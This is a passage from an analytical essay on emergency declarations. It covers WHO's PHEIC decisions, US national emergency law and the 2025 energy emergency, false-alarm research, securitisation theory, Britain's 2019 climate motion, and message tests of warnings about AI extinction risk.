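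Five years later WHO made the opposite mistake. It reported Ebola in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, had called the epidemic out of control in June. In emails obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. In 2015 an independent panel called the delay unjustifiable. Money and staff arrived after the declaration. In September the United Nations asked for nearly US$1 billion, and the United States announced it would send troops to build treatment centres.

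Public attention followed a different timetable. Google searches for Ebola in the United States peaked in October, after doctors in Dallas diagnosed the country's first case.

WHO declared Covid-19 a public health emergency of international concern when there were fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. Many governments quickly restricted travel from China, against WHO's advice, but did much less to prepare for cases at home. On 5 February 2020, WHO asked for US$675 million to fund three months of preparation and response. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's response in 2021, called that February a lost month. American searches for the virus peaked in mid-March, as schools closed and soon after WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. That term had no legal effect under the International Health Regulations at the time, yet many people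 remember its use as the moment WHO sounded the alarm.

The two mpox declarations show that the same legal act can have different results. In July 2022 the committee split nine to six against a declaration, but Tedros declared a PHEIC two days after it met, as Channels TV's *Monkeypox* (2022) reports. Wealthy countries bought vaccine, but no African country received doses outside clinical trials until August 2024. That month, after mpox had surged in Congo, WHO declared a second PHEIC, and Congo received its first doses about three weeks later. But the second outbreak was centred in Africa, and the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, had declared its own emergency the day before WHO did. Donors could have been responding to either declaration, or to the outbreak itself.

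### Money and borders in 2026

The 2026 Ebola declaration came very early, but most of the funding was slower to follow. By 20 May, Tedros had approved US$3.9 million from WHO's contingency fund, which he can use without declaring a PHEIC. In June, WHO and Africa CDC sought US$518 million for a six-month plan (WHO, 2026). CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026) reported that WHO was still short of more than half the money it needed by mid-July.

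Donors then promised far more, about US$2.9 billion in cash and goods according to Africa CDC's September figures. But Yeni Şafak's *Africa CDC warns two-thirds of pledged Ebola funds remain undisbursed* reports that two thirds had not arrived by November, which implies that only about US$1 billion had. Meanwhile, Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reports that some health workers had gone unpaid since August and were striking. A pledge is a form of policy uptake, and here the failure to implement it fully reportedly left nurses unpaid.

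The Ebola response in Congo grew from two laboratories able to diagnose the disease to more than two dozen, with close to 2,000 treatment beds by November (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026). New cases halved in Bunia, an early centre of the outbreak, but Congo as a whole was still reporting 400 to 500 new cases a week.

Governments moved much faster to restrict travel. On the day of the declaration, WHO advised all countries not to close their borders or restrict travel or trade. The next day, a US entry ban took effect for some recent visitors to Congo, Uganda and South Sudan. By 25 May, Bahrain, Jordan and Rwanda also had entry bans, according to AsiaOne's *Ebola travel restrictions 2026* (2026). MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* also lists Canada, which barred residents of the three African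 countries for 90 days, and the Bahamas, which barred them for 30. Uganda closed its border with Congo for four weeks, except to food, cargo and emergency teams.

WHO said such measures "have no basis in science" and argued that closures push people towards informal crossings where nobody screens them. This argument is strong against closing the land border between Congo and Uganda, but weaker against a ban on arrivals in the Bahamas. The concern that WHO called most critical, that restrictions can harm local economies and the response itself, applies to both. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that Tedros visited Kampala in June and asked governments to reconsider their restrictions on Uganda, which was reporting its cases openly. If countries lose trade and visitors because they report an outbreak promptly, the next country to have one has a reason to delay reporting it.

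### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

WHO declares a PHEIC because an outbreak is getting worse, and a worsening outbreak would attract money and attention anyway. Comparing what governments and donors did before and after a declaration therefore does not isolate the declaration's effect.

Suppose an outbreak produces 100 new cases in one fortnight, then 200, 400 and 800 in the next three. Donors ignore WHO and give US$10,000 per new case. If WHO declares a PHEIC after the second fortnight, donors will have given US$3 million in the four weeks before the declaration and US$12 million in the four weeks after. Funding will have quadrupled even though the declaration had no effect.

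If WHO declares an emergency near an outbreak's peak, comparing cases before and after also makes the declaration look more effective than it was. Mpox cases fell worldwide from August 2022, soon after the July declaration. But growth in Britain had already slowed in July, and many gay and bisexual men, who were most at risk, were changing their behaviour and getting vaccinated. The declaration may have encouraged some of this, but we can't tell from the timing how much.

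WHO waited 138 days to declare the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency in 2014, and two days to declare the Congolese one in 2026. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* reports 635 confirmed cases in the first 100 days of the West African epidemic and 5,515 in the first 100 days of the Congolese one. The earlier declaration did not cause the higher count. In Congo, the virus had circulated undetected for some time, fighting had displaced over 100,000 people in the area, and laboratories may have confirmed a larger share of infections than in 2014.

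It is also hard to tell whether the declaration caused the travel bans. MyJoyOnline reports that it prompted governments to impose them. The timing fits, but the first US ban came only three days after Congo announced the outbreak, so American officials may have been reacting to that news instead.

A better comparison would use outbreaks for which WHO convened a committee but declared no emergency. Hemmat and colleagues' list includes three from before Covid-19: the MERS coronavirus in 2013–15, yellow fever in 2016 and an Ebola outbreak in Congo's Equateur province in 2018. If donors gave much less to these than to equally serious outbreaks with a declaration, that would be evidence that declarations matter. But the committees judged these outbreaks less alarming, and there are too few of them to adjust for that. Interviews with the officials who released the money might reveal more, if researchers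 asked what the officials were planning before the declaration.

### All-or-nothing alarms and graded alerts

On 22 and 23 January 2020, WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus split almost evenly. Several members thought it too early to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) because of its "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO had no such level, so it did not declare an emergency for another week.

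Supporters of graded alerts argue that with a yes-or-no alarm, experts must stay silent about dangers that deserve a warning but not the highest one. Defenders of a single alarm reply that governments will treat any lower level as permission to wait. Simple arithmetic shows that both arguments have some merit.

Let *p* be the probability that an outbreak is dangerous. Suppose that a full alarm over a harmless outbreak costs 1 unit in lost trade and credibility, and that silence about a dangerous one costs 3. To keep things simple, suppose also that a full alarm prevents the whole of that loss. With only these two options, WHO should sound the alarm when

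3*p* > 1 − *p*

or when *p* is above 25%. Now add an amber alert that costs only 0.2 if the outbreak is harmless, but prevents only half of the loss if it is dangerous. The best choice at each level of probability becomes:

| Probability that the outbreak is dangerous | Without an amber alert | With an amber alert |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | Silence | Silence |
| 12% to 25% | Silence | Amber |
| 25% to 35% | Full alarm | Amber |
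| Above 35% | Full alarm | Full alarm |

The amber alert leads WHO to warn governments earlier but delays a PHEIC declaration, because WHO now has a less drastic option. In January 2020 it might have given governments an extra week's notice, but it might also have postponed the PHEIC declaration beyond 30 January.

The result depends heavily on whether governments respond to an intermediate (amber) alert. If the alert prevented only a tenth of the loss instead of half, it would never be the best choice. Many governments did little to prepare at home even after the full alarm in 2020, so there is reason to doubt they would have done much at amber. An amber alert would be more useful if it automatically released money or staff, because it would depend less on ministers taking notice.

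Grades also have to measure what people think they measure. In 2009 the highest phase meant that influenza had spread widely, but much of the public thought it meant the disease was severe.

During the negotiations over the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, governments rejected an "early action alert" for events below the level of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and instead added a "pandemic emergency" above that level. A WHO emergency committee as divided as the one in January 2020 would therefore still have to choose between a PHEIC and no formal alarm.

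### How a US President declares a national emergency

In the United States, the President alone decides whether to declare a national emergency and does not need an expert committee. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after senators discovered that emergencies dating back to 1933 were still in force. The Act regulates how Presidents declare emergencies but does not define "emergency". The President publishes the declaration and sends it to Congress.

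The Act itself grants almost no powers. Those come from provisions in many other laws that apply only during a national emergency. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, has counted more than 120 of them. One lets the military build without the usual approval from Congress, and another lets the President call up reservists. The President must name the provisions he intends to use, and he can't use an emergency power that no law provides. Only a President can activate these powers, so none took effect when Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in December 2026.

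The President can end a national emergency or let it lapse on its anniversary by not renewing it. Renewal takes only a notice to Congress. For more than four decades, Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

Congress can also end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the President can veto it. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without his agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such arrangements unconstitutional, and Congress changed the procedure two years later. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, which he was using to fund a wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. In 2023 Joe Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 national emergency. By then many people were tired of restrictions,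 and several states had curbed health officials' powers.

### An emergency that called for more construction

On 20 January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency. He said the country's energy supply was far too small and its electricity grid increasingly unreliable, and he told federal agencies to use whatever emergency powers they had to speed up drilling, mining, pipelines and power plants. He used the declaration to remove restraints, including environmental reviews that exist partly as a precaution, whereas people who call a technology risk an emergency usually want to add restraints.

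The order does not mention artificial intelligence. It comes closest in a warning that the situation will soon deteriorate because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology". Trump made the connection the next day, when he helped launch Stargate, a venture to build AI data centres, and promised to use emergency declarations to get its power supply built. His April 2025 order on the electricity grid cites AI data centres as a cause of rising demand.

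The case for an emergency was stronger for electricity than for oil. The United States was already the world's largest producer of oil and gas, but its electricity demand was growing again after many years of little change. New power plants take years to build, so the reaction time could plausibly exceed the time left. Yet the order's definition of energy includes coal, oil, gas, uranium and hydropower but leaves out wind and solar power, which developers can often build faster than other kinds of power plant. Excluding them would have made little sense if the only aim had been to add electricity quickly.

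Some agencies acted on the order within months. In April 2025 the Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that cut environmental assessments, which it said could take up to a year, to 14 days, and fuller reviews, which could take two years, to 28 days. In May it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits for building in wetlands and waterways, also introduced faster procedures for energy projects. These changes in how agencies made decisions came much sooner than most councils' climate plans, but faster approvals do not show that the projects produced energy sooner.

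Some of what followed didn't depend on the declaration. In May 2025, just before a coal-fired power plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open. The department cited the energy emergency, but its authority came from the Federal Power Act, which doesn't require a presidential declaration. The administration was also weakening environmental reviews through ordinary rule-making, so some projects would probably have moved faster without the declaration.

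Opponents tried to stop the emergency in Congress and in court. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to end it. A majority would probably not have been enough, because Trump could have vetoed the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. In May fifteen states sued, arguing that no energy emergency existed and that agencies were unlawfully bypassing environmental protections.

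## How emergency claims provoke resistance and narrow debate

The fifteen states that sued over the US energy emergency objected both to the claim that there was an emergency and to the measures taken under it. People often raise these objections together, but they can raise one without the other. Bromley council, for example, refused to declare a climate emergency but still set an early net zero target.

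*Backlash* is the additional opposition provoked by an emergency frame or the measures taken under it. Pollsters may well count someone who dislikes climate emergency declarations as part of a backlash, even if that person already disliked climate policy in 2015 and so doesn't belong in the count.

When people resist an emergency declaration, it can be hard to tell what they are rejecting. In April 2026, forecasters issued a red warning across New Zealand's North Island for former tropical cyclone Vaianu, and some councils in the Hawke's Bay region declared local emergencies. One mayor refused, suggesting that the country was becoming "woke" about emergency declarations. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) points out that New Zealand's declarations are mainly legal and operational tools. The mayor was therefore refusing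 legal powers as well as the word "emergency", and it is unclear whether the mayor would have objected to evacuating a street without a declaration.

In the experiments on climate terminology, the word "emergency" alone had little effect on conservatives or liberals. Most resistance to emergency claims probably comes from other sources, such as warnings that seem to have been wrong, measures that last too long, and distrust of the people in charge.

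### False alarms

In mid-2026 Wellington declared a local emergency and ordered evacuations because forecasters expected a heavy swell to flood houses on the coast. Hundreds of people left. The waves, one of them about 10 metres high, did little damage. Journalists asked whether the warning had been an overreaction that would make people ignore the next one.

Tornado warnings in the United States are a good test of whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. The *false alarm ratio*, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, is about 75%. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared places with different ratios and found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. This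 is consistent with people ignoring warnings, but casualty records don't show how people responded to them.

Surveys that asked people what they did have produced conflicting results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. In counties where the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people took any protective action were about 18% lower. By this estimate, if 60% of people act where half of the warnings are false, about 48% act where three quarters are false.

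Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. Their sample was large enough to make this a real disagreement, since their published estimates imply that a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio could have lowered the odds of acting by about 6% at most. However, the ratio averaged about 87% across the counties in their data, so they were mostly comparing places with many false alarms to places with even more. They also relied on people's memories of tornadoes that might have happened long before.

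In both studies, people had little idea how often their local warnings were false. Nearly two thirds of those whom Trainor and colleagues interviewed put the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and people in the south-east guessed a ratio of 39%, less than half the true figure. This casts doubt on the "cry wolf" explanation, in which people notice false alarms and learn to ignore warnings. False alarms might instead reduce trust in forecasters even if people don't keep track of how many there are. Trust was slightly lower in counties with higher ratios, but the link between false alarms and behaviour remained after Trainor and colleagues adjusted for trust, so lower trust can't be the whole explanation either.

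People's beliefs about false alarms don't have a consistent effect on how they respond to warnings. Among 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan, those who thought flood warnings were often false were less likely to evacuate, according to *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*. Lim and colleagues found a small relationship in the opposite direction. Their participants mostly expected to feel relieved and grateful after a false alarm, and 58% said it would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings.

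Counties with many false alarms may differ from others in other ways, but an experiment avoids this problem. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid. They varied how often the advice was a false alarm. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low, and reducing it slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost helped them make better decisions and led them to follow the advice more often.

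*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, a study of volcano warnings, notes that compliance suffers most when people read alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Giving a probability may help, because someone told there is a 30% chance of an eruption has less reason to feel deceived if none occurs.

People can also forgive a single mistake. In October 2024 a military explosion set off Israel's earthquake warning system, which sent a false alert to more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found most still willing to follow the system's guidance, although they tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts. This was the system's first public alert, so the survey can't show how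 people would react to repeated false alerts. In the American town of Carnation, where a siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she no longer trusts it and would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

People learn within an hour whether a tornado warning was right, and they may get another the next month. They can't repeatedly test a claim that the climate is an emergency in this way, so the weather studies apply better to repeated deadlines than to the claim itself. Prevention can also make a correct warning look false. If the council recalls the soil bacterium and the woods survive, residents will see that the trees are healthy and the recall was expensive. Eaves and colleagues recommend public reviews after each event, which California requires, so that people can see what officials knew when they decided. A review would help most in cases like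 H1N1 influenza in 2009, where critics judged the alarm by what was learned later.

### Fatigue

A false alarm may disrupt people's lives for an evening, but Covid-19 restrictions did so for months at a time. In March 2020 England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that people would tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. Hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence behind this warning.

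*Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* defines pandemic fatigue as a gradually growing weariness of protective behaviour and of news about the pandemic. In surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, those with more fatigue reported following the recommendations less. The causation could run the other way, since people who have stopped wearing masks may explain it by saying they are fed up. The researchers therefore also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,584 people, in which manipulating the loss of motivation that fatigue involves reduced people's intention to follow the recommendations.

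Fatigue can weaken intentions, but that doesn't mean compliance collapsed. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed a Dutch cohort of 20,475 people over six survey rounds between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most measures roughly tracked the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules, whereas fatigue alone would have made it fall steadily. Adherence was mostly stable. But the first round came nine months into the pandemic, so the study would have missed an early decline like the one in the United States, where support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then held steady until November.

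That American result comes from *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, which also describes a German experiment in which a longer lockdown reduced public acceptance more than a more extensive one did. Surveys in five cities in Australia, Britain and the United States found that people wore masks and followed other measures less over time.

A decline in precautions can also have causes other than fatigue. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* found that pregnant women and new mothers in Sweden took fewer precautions as the pandemic went on. By the last questionnaire, in December 2021, vaccination was widespread, and a vaccinated woman who saw her friends again may have correctly concluded that she was in less danger. But a British study found that people did not relax after vaccination. General exhaustion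 would also not explain why the Swedish women used masks more over time, even though Sweden did not officially recommend them.

Fatigue should be a greater problem for measures that people have to repeat every day, such as keeping away from friends, than for one-off changes such as replacing a boiler. Climate campaigners who want new infrastructure therefore have less reason to worry about fatigue than health officials do, unless they also ask the public to stay alarmed for thirty years.

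### Laws that took emergency powers back

People can obey a rule and still resent it. By September 2021, at least 26 US states had passed laws that permanently weakened officials' powers to protect public health, according to a count by Kaiser Health News.

In May 2021 Pennsylvania's voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that end a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky's legislature limited many of the governor's emergency orders to 30 days. Michigan's legislators repealed a 1945 law that had given governors emergency powers with no time limit, after the state's Supreme Court had ruled it unconstitutional. Ohio's legislators gave themselves power to cancel health orders and restricted local health boards' power to quarantine people.

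These laws left governors free to declare emergencies. All fifty had done so by mid-March 2020, with little dispute at the time. The legislators objected to how long the powers lasted and who controlled them.

Party conflict explains part of this. In Pennsylvania, Kentucky and Michigan, a Republican legislature faced a Democratic governor and would have welcomed limits on the governor's power anyway. But Ohio's Republican legislators overrode a Republican governor's veto, and in March 2021 New York's Democratic legislature took back special powers it had given Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat who by then was also fighting several scandals. A researcher could estimate how much of the legislation was backlash by comparing states with the same party in control but different restrictions. If resentment was the cause, states with longer closures should have passed more limits on the governor.

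Emergencies can also strengthen the executive. McHugh and colleagues cite research finding that American presidents gained power relative to Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after the 2008 financial crisis. One likely reason the outcome differed in 2020 is that the orders closed most voters' own schools, churches and workplaces, whereas surveillance and bank rescues were easier to ignore day to day. If so, emergency measures that people hardly notice will provoke less backlash, even when they deserve more scrutiny.

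### Securitisation and how it fails

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security* (1998). In their account, an issue becomes a security matter when people present it and accept it as one, whatever the size of the danger. A speaker makes a *securitising move* by claiming that something valuable, such as a state or a forest, faces a threat to its survival. The move succeeds if the relevant audience accepts the claim, so that the speaker can justify exceptional measures.

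An emergency claim can fail because of who makes it. An ecologist who says that a soil bacterium will destroy the nation's forests is less likely to persuade a parliament than a defence minister making the same claim. Buzan and his colleagues thought that politicians, officials and security agencies were the most likely to succeed, though never certain to. In *‘Climate Emergency’*, Wight (2020) examined 18 British documents on climate policy and found that campaign groups and opposition parties, which had the least power to act, used the emergency frame openly, while government departments and the governing Conservatives tended to reject it.

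An audience may also trust the speaker but doubt that survival is at stake. Albert (2022), in *Climate emergency and securitization politics*, reports that attempts to securitise climate change have failed by the standards of the original theory, because the consequences of climate change seemed distant, abstract, uncertain and contested. No state had suspended its ordinary democratic procedures to cut emissions faster.

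An emergency claim also usually has more than one audience. Parliament might accept that the bacterium threatens the forests while farmers refuse to believe it, and inspectors would then need police protection to enter the fields. Finally, everyone may accept the claim and carry on as before. The House of Commons climate emergency motion of 2019, for example, brought no exceptional powers.

Buzan and his colleagues count a claim as successful if it wins enough acceptance to make exceptional measures possible, whether or not a government adopts them. This makes success hard to verify, because an observer has to judge what the public would have tolerated. Other scholars think exceptional measures are the wrong result to look for. Albert cites Angela Oels, who argues that security agencies absorbed climate change into their routines through scenario planning and climate modelling, without breaking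 any rules.

Under American emergency law, a President can activate exceptional powers whether or not the public believes him. Public acceptance still matters afterwards, when Congress votes or judges rule, but by then agencies may have been using the powers for months. The theory therefore fits a campaigner trying to persuade a parliament better than a leader already authorised by statute to act.

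### Hulme's case against emergency politics

Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, accepts that climate change is a serious problem, but in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* (2019) and other work he objects to the political effects of treating it as an emergency with a deadline.

Hulme's argument is roughly that if disaster follows unless emissions fall by a certain date, cutting emissions outranks everything else. Anyone who asks what a policy will do to poor households, or whether the money would save more lives in a hospital, seems to be wasting time. Authority passes to whoever claims to know the fastest way to cut emissions. Yet people disagree about climate policy partly because they value different things, and measuring the atmosphere cannot settle how much today's poor should give up for people not yet born. A deadline makes this political choice look like a technical one.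 McHugh and colleagues summarise his position as a warning that the language of emergency encourages a "state of exception" outside established democratic processes and sidelines goals such as reducing poverty. Hulme would prefer to pursue climate policy within a wider set of aims, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

Britain's experience with diesel cars shows the kind of harm Hulme has in mind. From 2001 the government taxed new cars according to their carbon dioxide emissions. This favoured diesel engines, which emit less carbon dioxide than petrol engines but more of the nitrogen oxides that damage people's lungs. But nobody had declared a climate emergency in 2001, so governments can focus on a single number without one. Hulme still needs to show that an emergency frame makes this more likely.

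There is a little evidence that emergency claims narrow debate. The London boroughs' climate emergency declarations rarely mentioned adapting to floods and heat, though the boroughs may have dealt with adaptation in other documents.

His critics reply that emergencies can also bring more people into politics. Albert draws on the political theorist Andreas Kalyvas, who argues that in extraordinary moments citizens, and not only rulers, remake the basic rules. The school strikers had no votes, yet they changed what parliaments discussed. According to Utrecht University's summary of the review by James Patterson and colleagues, new groups may gain a platform when governments recognise an emergency. Hurlbert argues that "risk" is too weak a frame and that the newer frames help bring about transformative change. Albert doesn't think participation is guaranteed. He expects speed, justice and democratic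 inclusion to conflict, and acknowledges that upheaval has sometimes ended in unchecked state power and repression of dissent.

Supporters of declarations can also cite the 300 local declarations studied by Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues, none of which a council used to justify authoritarian measures. This is reassuring about councils but much weaker evidence about national governments, because a town council has hardly any rules it could suspend. The US energy emergency is a better test, and under it the Interior Department drastically shortened environmental reviews. One goal displaced others, much as Hulme feared, although in this case the government's goal was more drilling.

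I find the worry that emergency claims crowd out other goals more persuasive than the worry that they lead to a state of exception, at least for climate policy in established democracies. Busy officials trying to meet a target by a set date can neglect other goals without any special powers.

### Britain's 2019 declaration

McHugh and colleagues describe four pathways that can follow when someone calls climate change an emergency. A politician's pathway depends on whether she believes the claim and whether it helps or threatens her. They use "treatment policy" to mean policy that addresses the causes of a problem, unlike "placebo policy". The last column applies the scheme to Britain.

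| Pathway | Political aim | Likely response | British example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency as an opportunity | Blame those in charge and change the status quo | Treatment policy | Labour and Extinction Rebellion in 2019 |
| Emergency as a threat | Spread the blame and defend the status quo | Placebo policy | Ministers who let a non-binding motion pass |
| A future risk but no emergency | Limit blame and seek cross-party agreement | Measures to reduce the risk | The government's request for advice on net zero |
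| No emergency | Defend the status quo | No change | Opponents of any new target |

Britain adopted a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 eight weeks after the House of Commons approved its emergency motion. The law came mainly by the third pathway, through expert advice about a future risk, rather than from the emergency declaration. The government had asked its statutory climate advisers about such a target in October 2018, before the large protests, and they published their answer the day after the motion. The protests may still have made the advice easier to accept.

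Some actors take more than one pathway. Wight found that the British institutions that rejected the emergency frame still used emergency techniques, without using the word, when preparing for floods and other impacts. They seem to have found the idea useful for protecting the existing order but threatening when it required them to change that order.

The scheme also doesn't account for policy reversal. Its fourth pathway ends with no change in policy, yet Reform UK campaigned to abolish existing targets and blamed other parties for adopting them. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which most of their MPs had supported in 2008. The scheme needs a fifth pathway for backlash, in which politicians see an opportunity in opposing an emergency that others have declared.

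Patterson and colleagues' review is more useful here because it recognises that an emergency frame can have opposite effects. According to Utrecht University's summary, the frame may focus public attention or overwhelm people with competing crises. It may give new groups a platform or give opponents momentum. It may speed up decisions or remove the chance to "puzzle" over solutions that people can accept. It may lead to lasting change or only to pressure for a return to normal.

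Attention to the climate rose sharply in Britain in 2019, but within a year Covid-19 had displaced it. Six parliamentary committees set up a citizens' assembly, in which 108 people chosen by lottery spent several weekends discussing climate policy. Hulme's critics hope for this kind of wider participation. However, Parliament had already set the target of net zero by 2050, so the members could discuss how to reach it but not whether to.

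In June 2019, the Commons debated the 2050 target for about 90 minutes and passed it without a vote, using an ordinary procedure for amending the Climate Change Act. MPs did not have to settle who would pay for new boilers or what would happen to North Sea oil workers. There was very little "productive friction", which Patterson and colleagues recommend in amounts that hold politicians' attention without overwhelming them.

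By 2025 the Conservatives and Reform UK were attacking net zero mainly for its cost, and the word "emergency" was a minor part of their case. Energy prices had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the two parties were competing for the same voters, so the opposition might have grown even if Parliament had debated the target at length. In a longer debate, MPs would at least have had to propose a way of sharing the costs before people started paying them.

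## What message tests show about warnings on advanced AI

Some campaigners who warn about advanced AI talk about *existential risk from AI*, the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others talk about lost jobs, chatbots that befriend children, or the water and electricity that data centres use. Researchers have mostly compared these warnings with each other, and extinction came last in two separate rankings. These comparisons are good evidence about which warnings people prefer, but much weaker evidence that warnings of extinction don't work.

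The main tests varied the danger described but not the label, so they can't show whether "AI emergency" would do better or worse than "AI risk". The closest evidence on the word "emergency" is still from the climate experiments, where it made little difference. One explanation for this was that people had already made up their minds about the climate, and it is unclear whether the same is true of AI. *UK Compass*, which combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that the public "has already made up its mind on AI". By contrast, *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls public opinion on AI risk "very flexible".

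Both could be right if people are sure that they want AI regulated but unsure how much it matters compared with rents or hospitals. The word "emergency" might then affect how important people think AI is more than whether they support regulating it. A researcher could test this with two versions of a news article, only one of which calls AI an emergency, as long as the survey asked people to rank AI against other issues and not only whether it worried them.

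### Eighteen messages about AI

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 short messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports the results. The survey used three messages on each of six themes. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

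Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a campaigns agency, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Early warnings of mortal danger had moved all four to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from a June 2025 survey, and the paper presents the message test as validating that choice.

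The detailed results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests, which describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, and messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people.

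Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. A single unpopular one ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore") pulled down the average for mental health. People picked the theme's other messages as best about as often as worst. A badly written message could have lowered the average for extinction in the same way.

### How best-worst choice works

Pollsters call the method MaxDiff, or best-worst choice. Each participant saw four of the 18 messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Over 15 rounds, each participant saw every message three or four times, for a total of about 3,500 views per message across the sample. Participants have to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale many would call everything very important.

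Suppose the campaigners against the soil bacterium show 100 residents four slogans and ask each to pick the best and the worst. A slogan's score is the number of residents who picked it as best minus the number who picked it as worst.

| Slogan | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could reach the school playing field | 45 | 5 | +40 |
| It could cost farm workers their jobs | 35 | 10 | +25 |
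| It could ruin your walks in the woods | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| It could destroy the world's forests | 5 | 60 | −55 |

The scores always add up to zero, so when one slogan scores higher, at least one other must score lower. The slogan about the world's forests came last because residents liked the other three better, which doesn't show that it would put anyone off.

To measure the slogans' effect, the campaigners would have to send each one to a different group of residents and send nothing to a fifth group. If 1% of people who receive nothing write to a councillor, compared with 6% for the playing field slogan and 4% for the one about the world's forests, then even the forests slogan, which scored worst, quadruples the response rate. If 1% of every group writes, even the slogan with a score of +40 has no effect. Best-worst choice would give the same table in both cases, because it ranks messages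 by appeal and does not measure whether they persuade anyone.

Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a control group that saw no message, so their data can't show whether reading about extinction makes people less willing to act than reading nothing. Without that comparison, the data can't support the paper's suggestion that building a movement around catastrophic risk might be "counterproductive".

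The test also relies on people's predictions about themselves. In the Extinction Rebellion trial, focus groups preferred polite invitations, but the urgent instruction drew more clicks. The American focus groups raise a similar doubt about messages on jobs. Participants cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They could pick a message about jobs as the most compelling and then respond by taking a course rather than signing a petition.

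An average score can also hide the small minority on whom mobilisation depends. A slogan that most residents dislike could still prompt more letters than one everybody quite likes. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI, a confederation of groups campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, gained 681 volunteers in one week of September 2026. A random sample of 1,063 Americans would almost certainly include none of these volunteers.

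### Why extinction might rank low

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score, all of which they acknowledge inferring from research on other subjects. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve very quickly. They also engage less with dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives.

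The explanation about death fits the results badly. The themes of weapons of mass destruction and children both scored higher than extinction, yet they also remind people of death. When focus group participants talked about children, they repeatedly mentioned the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

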